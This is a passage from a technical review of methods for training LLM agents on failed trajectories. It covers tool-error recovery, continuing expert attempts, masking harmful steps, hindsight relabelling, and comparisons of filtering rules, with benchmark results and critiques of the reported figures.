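For badly formatted calls, fixed rules produce the message. For other mistakes, a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B model writes it after comparing the failed call with the correct one. Zhang and colleagues instruct this simulator not to reveal the answer, and in their human evaluation, 96 percent of the messages followed that instruction. However, their example of an acceptable message is that a parameter "expects value OPEN", which nearly reveals the answer. Some real services return messages this specific, but others return only an error code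 or nothing. The OpenAgent agent trained by reinforcement learning already handled replies with clear instructions but had trouble with empty ones, so training on detailed messages may teach the easier skill of following clear instructions.

The method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 42.75 to 46.75 percent on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. It also raised the recovery rate, which Zhang and colleagues define as the chance of eventual success after at least one failed call, by 5.7 percentage points. The method combines the model's current errors, extra attempts and informative messages, so these gains don't show how much training on a fixed set of errors with the same messages would have helped.

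Chen and colleagues train agents with reinforcement learning in which the environment causes the failures. Bench2Robust assigns each training task to one of three situations: the original tool works after a retry, the agent has to switch to an equivalent tool, or the task can no longer be completed. This prevents randomly drawn failures from rewarding a bad habit by chance. For example, if the failures always went away after a while, an agent could do well by repeating every failed call.

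Ordinary attempts by the untrained model contained too few successful recoveries to learn from. Chen and colleagues therefore gave the agent notes during training that listed substitute tools, rules for recovery and estimates of how often past attempts had recovered from each error. The notes serve a similar purpose to the hints in CUA-Recovery-Train. The table shows the share of 402 new retail tasks that Qwen3-4B completed. The last column covers tests in which the agent also had tools that could replace the usual ones.

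| Agent in the test | Reliable tools | Failures, usual tools | Failures, additional tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Untrained, with notes | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, with notes | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

As with PALADIN, help at run time improved results more than training did. With the usual tools, notes alone added 16.8 points and reinforcement learning alone added 6.3. For Qwen3-8B, the gains were 6.0 and 4.1 points, respectively. The system updated its estimates after each test task according to whether the agent had succeeded. This gave the notes an advantage that might not exist in deployment, where a developer often doesn't learn the outcome so promptly.

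The trained behavior transferred only weakly. Without further training or notes for the new setting, the agent gained 2.7 points on airline tasks with failures and 1.5 points on BFCL.

Bench2Robust also differs from PAFT in how it treats impossible tasks. Bench2Robust includes them in training but does not reward the agent for stopping, because such a reward could teach it to stop too soon. It leaves them out of its tests of task success, since the underlying benchmarks give no credit for a correct refusal. PAFT directly trains the agent to refuse impossible tasks, and in its own test the agent does so almost every time. A fair test of either approach would mix solvable and impossible tasks that begin with the same error message, and would count both false answers and unnecessary refusals.

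## Training on failed trajectories instead of discarding them

A developer who uses RFT already has many examples of real errors in the attempts that the filter rejected. Most actions in these attempts are sound, and many of the attempts come from tasks that the expert never solved. Adding the failures to the training data unchanged usually makes the agent worse than training on successes alone. Some methods instead train only on the good steps, while others rewrite the request to match what the attempt achieved.

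### What the filter throws away

Slinko and colleagues used SWE-smith, a collection of about 25,000 attempts at software tasks, 61 percent of which failed. They examined 20 trajectories by hand and found that at most 24 percent of the steps in failed attempts were mistakes. The sample is small, and a step can look correct but depend on an earlier error, such as a careful fix to the wrong file. But even if the true error rate were much higher, the discarded data would still contain many usable steps.

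Failed attempts also tend to be longer. In the dataset of *ReCast* (2026), a paper on representing the steps of agent systems, 1,496 failed attempts average 25.9 steps and 1,044 successful ones average 17.2, so the failures contain 68 percent of all the steps. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed attempts were between 12.6 and 82.5 percent longer across three software agents and two benchmarks. Keeping only successful attempts therefore removes many of the histories in which an agent has already taken many steps.

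Task difficulty may explain this pattern. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 trajectories, in which the link between length and failure reverses once they control for difficulty. Hard tasks take more steps and fail more often, so a filter that removes hard tasks also removes long histories.

### The tilt towards easy tasks

If an expert solves one task in 90 percent of attempts and another in 10 percent, the kept data contain nine demonstrations of the easy task for each one of the hard task. A developer can even this out by limiting demonstrations per task, but tasks the expert never solves will still have none.

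In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) used WebShop, a simulated store with over a million products, where an agent has to find and buy an item that fits a request. GPT-4 succeeded in 4,106 of 11,338 attempts, so nearly two thirds of the training tasks had no successful demonstration. They trained Llama 3 8B on GPT-4's successes, let it attempt the tasks, added its own successes to the data and repeated the process. It still failed on roughly half of the tasks that GPT-4 had not solved.

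Many of the unsolved tasks require skills that easy tasks don't. When no product on the first page of search results fits the request, the agent has to click "Next", but the trained agent often picked an unsuitable product instead. GPT-4 clicked "Next" in 16.8 percent of tasks, but many of those attempts failed for other reasons, so the filter removed them along with the useful clicks.

Another example involves going back after a mistake. Asked for a black wall lamp under $100, GPT-3.5 opened a table lamp's page by mistake, then returned to the search. The trained agent could solve this task from the beginning, but its training data lacked this kind of history. When Lan and colleagues started it on the table lamp's page, it did not go back.

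*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu et al., 2026) reports the same skew. Its agents fine-tune small language models, and one filter keeps an attempt only if the resulting model improved on its target task. Attempts at difficult mathematics rarely produced an improvement, so the filter removed most of them. Gao and colleagues attribute their agent's weakness on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, to this filtering.

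### Taking over from the expert's failures

To recover the useful parts of failed expert attempts, Lan and colleagues let the agent continue them from several points:

1. They fine-tune the agent on the expert's successful trajectories.
2. The agent attempts every training task from the beginning. It also takes over each expert trajectory, successful or not, at five evenly spaced points.
3. If the agent succeeds after taking over, the expert's earlier actions may have been useful, and the combined trajectory can serve as a demonstration of the task.
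4. If the agent succeeds from one point but fails from the next, the method assumes that the expert made a mistake in between. If the agent succeeds again from a later point, the expert must have repaired the mistake.
5. The agent trains on at most one solution per task and one repair per expert trajectory. The training code masks the actions before the repair, so the agent doesn't learn the mistake. The process then returns to step 2.

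Suppose GPT-4, the expert, clicks "Next" and later buys the wrong shirt. If the student agent takes over after the click and buys the right one, the click is added to the training data. The combined trajectory succeeds, as in the expert corrections of Lauffer and colleagues, but in their method the student begins and the expert finishes.

The method requires an environment that can return to any intermediate state, which is easy in a simulated store but often impossible with live services. It also tries each point only once per round, so a lucky continuation can make a bad expert action look useful.

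The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed, and the column headings give the number of expert attempts available. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of science experiments.

| Training data | WebShop (11,338) | WebShop (2,835) | ScienceWorld (2,120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All expert attempts | 37.2 | 39.6 | 53.0 |
| Successful expert attempts | 46.4 | 39.6 | 61.0 |
| RFT, six attempts per task and round | 53.6 | 41.4 | 62.5 |
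| Continuations of expert attempts | 58.4 | 46.8 | 68.5 |
| The same, with GPT-3.5 attempts added | 62.0 | 50.0 | – |

The paper's summary compares 62.0 with 53.6 percent, but the higher figure also reflects additional expert data and nearly twice as many attempts by the agent. With the same expert data and number of attempts, the gain over RFT was 4.8 to 6.0 points. The WebShop scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests that there were 500 test tasks and that each score is uncertain by about 2 points. Any one of these gains could be partly due to chance, but there was a gain on all three datasets, and a second model, Mistral 7B, gained 4.6 points on the smaller WebShop set.

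More attempts from the beginning did not close the gap. In a one-round comparison on the smaller WebShop set, ordinary sampling from the beginning stayed below 40 percent even with 11 attempts per task, while starting from the expert's intermediate states reached 40 percent with two.

### Masking the harmful steps

Step Rejection Fine-Tuning, the method of Slinko and colleagues, requires no new attempts and no control over the environment. A second model, the critic, reads each failed trajectory and marks the steps to leave out of training. The loss becomes

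$$\mathcal{L}_w(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau}\sum_t w_{\tau,t}\,\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $w_{\tau,t}$ is 0 for a harmful step in a failed trajectory and 1 for every other step.

The critic, Claude Sonnet 4, was instructed to imagine the shortest correct solution and then label each step good, unnecessary or harmful. It did not know whether the attempt had passed the tests. Labelling 5,000 failed trajectories cost $660.

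A masked step stays in the history, as in the expert corrections of Lauffer and colleagues, so the student can learn to fix a bug without learning to write it.

In the fifty-call version of the earlier example, where the agent repairs one failed call in ten, a thousand attempts contain about 110 repairs, and the success filter keeps 5 of them. A perfect critic that masks only the decisions to give up would keep all 110. But it would also keep the ordinary calls from the failed attempts, so there would still be only about one repair per 100 calls, as in the filtered data, while ten calls in 100 fail in use. Masking does not bring the share of repairs up to the failure rate, because an error that the agent did not repair leaves no corrective action to learn from.

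The student was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which resolved 7.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified issues before training. Each score below is an average over at least seven evaluations.

| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| 5,000 successes (RFT) | 30.9% |
| 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failures, harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
| The same, harmful steps in failures masked | 32.2% |
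| The same, harmful steps masked everywhere | 29.4% |

Training on failed attempts alone produced 90 percent as much improvement as training on successful ones. Most of what the student learned from this expert, such as how to search a codebase and submit a patch, was evidently present in both.

The cleanest evidence for masking comes from training on the 5,000 failures alone, because the trajectories are the same with and without it. Across five training runs, masking raised the score by 1.1 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.4 to 1.8. The full method's 1.3-point lead over RFT is less certain, because the full method used twice as many trajectories and two training runs with the same data differed by 1.1 points on average. SWE-smith has nearly 10,000 successful attempts, so RFT could have been trained on almost twice as many successes for a fairer comparison.

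On 444 steps that Slinko and colleagues labelled by hand, the critic found only 28 percent of the harmful ones, and 40 percent of the steps it flagged were not harmful. These errors may explain why also masking flagged steps in successful trajectories lowered the score by 2.8 points. Mistakes are probably rarer in those trajectories, so a larger share of the flagged steps would be good. Variation between training runs could also account for much of the drop.

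### Relabelling an attempt with the goal it reached

Relabelling, the practice that Eysenbach and colleagues analyzed, can also put failed attempts to use. It keeps the actions and changes the request.

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies this idea to WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and to the tool-use tasks of ToolBench. The pipeline first classifies each failure and discards attempts with serious reasoning errors. It then lists what the agent achieved. GPT-4o mini writes a request that the trajectory fulfils, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checks it. According to the paper's text, both models must approve the request, but its algorithm also accepts requests that GPT-4o mini rated slightly below the threshold and Qwen never checked. The accepted requests, paired with their trajectories, supply examples for SFT and for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor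 one text over another. For DPO, the preferred text pairs the trajectory with its new request, and the rejected text pairs it with the original request.

GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 500 successful and 3,000 failed attempts for WebArena, and the pipeline accepted 2,144 of the failures. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's success rates. The 200 WebArena test tasks did not appear in training.

| Training data | WebArena | ToolBench |
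|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 44.6% |
| Failures with their original requests | 13.9% | 54.8% |
| The same, with a note that the attempt failed | 14.5% | 55.6% |
| Successes | 17.8% | 61.2% |
| AgentHER | 26.5% | 72.6% |

Across four models and both benchmarks, AgentHER scored 7.6 to 11.4 points higher than training on successes alone. Some of this gain does not depend on correct relabelling. When Ding assigned requests to the trajectories at random, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 20.4 percent on WebArena, 2.6 points more than with successes alone. Some of the benefit may come from having more examples of how to operate a website. Removing the DPO stage lowered the full method's score to 24.0 percent.

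Some figures are also hard to reconcile with the stated procedure. Three runs on 200 pass-or-fail tasks can average 13.8 or 14.0 percent, but not 13.9. The evaluation may have included more runs than the paper reports, but the exact values deserve some caution.

Three annotators checked the new requests without seeing the models' confidence scores. With both models as judges, 4 of 137 accepted requests (2.9 percent) did not fit their trajectories, compared with 10 of 169 (5.9 percent) for GPT-4o mini alone. Both error rates are low, but the counts are too small to establish that the second judge halved the rate. The annotators also considered 12 of 31 rejected requests valid, so the pipeline discards some usable data.

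*Spinning Straw into Gold*, by Li, Wu and colleagues, uses relabelling while the agent is training. In their method, Hindsight Supervised Learning, the agent is a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reads each attempt. It lists every goal the agent achieved, even in attempts that also fulfilled the original request. For each goal, it cuts the trajectory where the agent reached the goal and masks the actions that did not contribute. The newest 100 demonstrations form a pool, from which training draws along with ordinary expert demonstrations. Each demonstration's chance of selection is proportional to

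$$w = \left(\frac{n}{T}\right)^{0.8} n,$$

where $T$ is its number of actions and $n$ the number relevant to the goal. This favors long, efficient solutions over trivial ones.

On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the method raised success in unfamiliar rooms from 78.4 to 97.8 percent. The gains were much smaller on a crafting game (70.0 to 75.1 percent) and on WebShop (an average score of 63.8 to 67.0 out of 100). An agent in ALFWorld often completes tasks it wasn't asked to do, while a WebShop attempt ends with a single purchase. Training on the agent's own successes without relabelling scored 76.9 percent in the unfamiliar rooms, no better than SFT.

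The failures account for less of this success than one might expect from the method's name. Li, Wu and colleagues tested a version that relabels only failed attempts, and labels each with only the last goal it reached. With 800 expert demonstrations, this version scored 67.9 percent in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 55.2 percent for plain SFT. With the full set of over 3,200, it scored 70.2 percent, below plain SFT's 78.4. A better agent fails less often, leaving fewer failures to relabel. The large gains came from collecting all the goals achieved along the way.

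In a manual check, 180 of 200 relabelled demonstrations were correct. One incorrect label described the agent as putting a cooled tomato in the fridge, although it never put the tomato there. This 10 percent error rate is higher than AgentHER's, but it did not prevent near-perfect scores on ALFWorld.

### What relabelling cannot restore

A relabelled attempt demonstrates only the goal the agent reached. If an agent finds the name behind a phone number but never the location, relabelling adds another demonstration of finding the name but none of getting from the name to the location. Relabelling also mixes actions that the agent chose for different goals, which Eysenbach and colleagues proved can make a policy worse.

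Relabelling also introduces its own bias towards easy tasks. In the ALFWorld data, the most common relabelled goals were simple requests to put one object somewhere. These were about twice as common as requests to put two objects somewhere, although the two types were similarly frequent in the expert data. Tasks that involve examining an object made up less than 5 percent of the relabelled set because the agent rarely completed one by accident. With 800 expert demonstrations, the agent succeeded on 100 percent of the simple requests and 55 percent of the examination tasks. The weighting formula can favor harder goals, but only those the agent has already reached.

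Failed trajectories are especially hard to use for teaching an agent how to react when a tool fails. If an agent completes three calls and gives up when the fourth fails, relabelling can turn the attempt into a demonstration of the first three calls, but the attempt doesn't show how to fix the fourth. Hindsight Supervised Learning cuts the trajectory before the failure if the relabelled goal was reached earlier. AgentHER keeps the whole trajectory, so it could even teach the agent to give up after the failed call.

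Ding's results fit this limitation. Relabelling attempts that failed because of a tool error improved performance by only about 2 points, compared with 11 to 13 points for unfinished attempts that had made progress. Tool errors caused 25.4 percent of the failures on ToolBench, and a rule-based version of the pipeline's first stage classes all such attempts as unrecoverable. The pipeline also rejected 76 percent of WebArena attempts that got stuck in loops, because they contained no useful intermediate result. Relabelling thus adds little in the situations that the success filter makes rare. A recovery trajectory needs an action that solves the problem, and relabelling with a new request or masking doesn't supply one.

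Relabelling failures also helps less with each repetition. Ding let the trained agent collect new failures and relabelled those too. The agent's WebArena score rose from 26.5 to 27.9 and then 28.2 percent, while the share of failures that the pipeline accepted fell from 71.5 to 66.0 percent.

### Comparisons of filtering rules

The argument for filtering out failed trajectories is that an agent trained on all of them also learns to repeat mistakes. The comparisons below test this by varying which trajectories are used for training. Each score uses its benchmark's own scale, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

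| Study and test | Successes only | Failures included | Same quantity of data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slinko and colleagues, successes or failures | 30.9 | 28.5 | Yes, 5,000 trajectories each |
| Slinko and colleagues, successes or a mixture | 30.9 | 28.5 | No, the mixture had twice as many |
| Lan and colleagues, large WebShop set | 46.4 | 37.2 | No, 4,106 against 11,338 |
| Lan and colleagues, small WebShop set | 39.6 | 39.6 | No, 1,045 against 2,835 |
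| Lan and colleagues, ScienceWorld | 61.0 | 53.0 | No, 1,489 against 2,120 |
| Ding, WebArena, successes or failures | 17.8 | 13.9 | No, 500 against 3,000 |
| Gao and colleagues, with a behavior filter | 53.3 | 30.7 | Sizes not reported |

Training only on successes gave the better result in six of the seven rows and tied in the seventh. Where the sets differ in size, the successful set was always smaller, so the amount of data cannot explain its advantage. The tie on the small WebShop set may mean that with only about 1,000 successes, the loss of data cancels the benefit of removing mistakes.

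The row with equal sizes also fails to isolate the effect of the filter, because it compares successes with failures, whereas a developer who skips the filter gets a mixture. For SWE-smith, a fair test would compare 5,000 successes with 5,000 trajectories of which 39 percent succeeded. The difference would probably be smaller than the 2.4 points between pure successes and pure failures. The successes also tend to come from easier tasks, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the actions' quality from the effect of the choice of tasks. Sampling one success and one failure from each task would remove the difference in tasks, but this only works for tasks with both outcomes.

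Gao and colleagues report the largest effect. Their agents get one GPU and five hours to improve a small language model. A score of 0 matches the small model before training, and 100 matches its developer's own fine-tuned version. They used two filters. The behavior filter removes trajectories with known bad habits, such as repeatedly changing the training recipe without examining errors, or never submitting a final model. The outcome filter keeps only trajectories with a measurable improvement on the target task.

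| Filter | Overall score | Settings improved | Settings with a completed training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior only | 30.66 | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Outcome only | 26.13 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Both | 53.29 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Before fine-tuning, the agent scored 5.80. Adding the outcome filter to the behavior filter raised the score by 22.6 points, and adding the behavior filter to the outcome filter raised it by 27.2. The trajectories that pass both filters are a subset of those that pass either one, so the best agent presumably had the least data. The outcome filter alone keeps attempts that succeeded despite poor methods. *Failure as a Process* describes a similar finding from AgentLens, a study of software agents in which many passing attempts were "Lucky Passes" that relied on brittle trial and error.

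The test behind these numbers has only 12 settings, and three function-calling settings account for more than half of the final lead over the behavior filter. The 4.5-point difference between the two single filters is therefore weak evidence that good behavior matters more than a good outcome. Gao and colleagues also did not train an agent on unfiltered trajectories. In a separate comparison, better instructions during data collection raised the share of usable trajectories from 42 to 56 percent, leaving fewer to filter out.

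Telling the model which attempts failed helps very little. In Ding's experiments, adding a note that marked the failed attempts improved training on failures by less than one point. Lan and colleagues tested a similar method on all their expert attempts and gained 0 to 1 point. Results are mixed for using failures as negative examples in DPO. This did better than SFT on successes in Ding's experiments and in those of Li, Wu and colleagues, but worse on all three of Lan and colleagues' datasets.

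### New tasks but familiar tools

Most of these tests use the same kind of environment that the data came from. Slinko and colleagues tested on new software issues with the same agent program and tools. Lan and colleagues used held-out tasks from WebShop and ScienceWorld, and Gao and colleagues tested only on the two versions of one benchmark for automated model training.

The two relabelling studies tested agents somewhat further from their training data. Li, Wu and colleagues included rooms absent from that data, though the available actions stayed the same. Ding trained an agent on WebArena and tested it on ToolBench, where it scored 9.5 points higher than an agent trained on successes. ToolBench involves new tools, so relabelled failures can help beyond the original website tasks.

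None of the five studies tested agents on a familiar tool whose behavior, error messages or reply format had changed since training. Unfiltered data would be most likely to help in such a test, since failed attempts contain more errors and unexpected replies. Agents trained on unfiltered data did worse than agents trained on filtered data in tests where errors and unexpected replies were no more common than during data collection.
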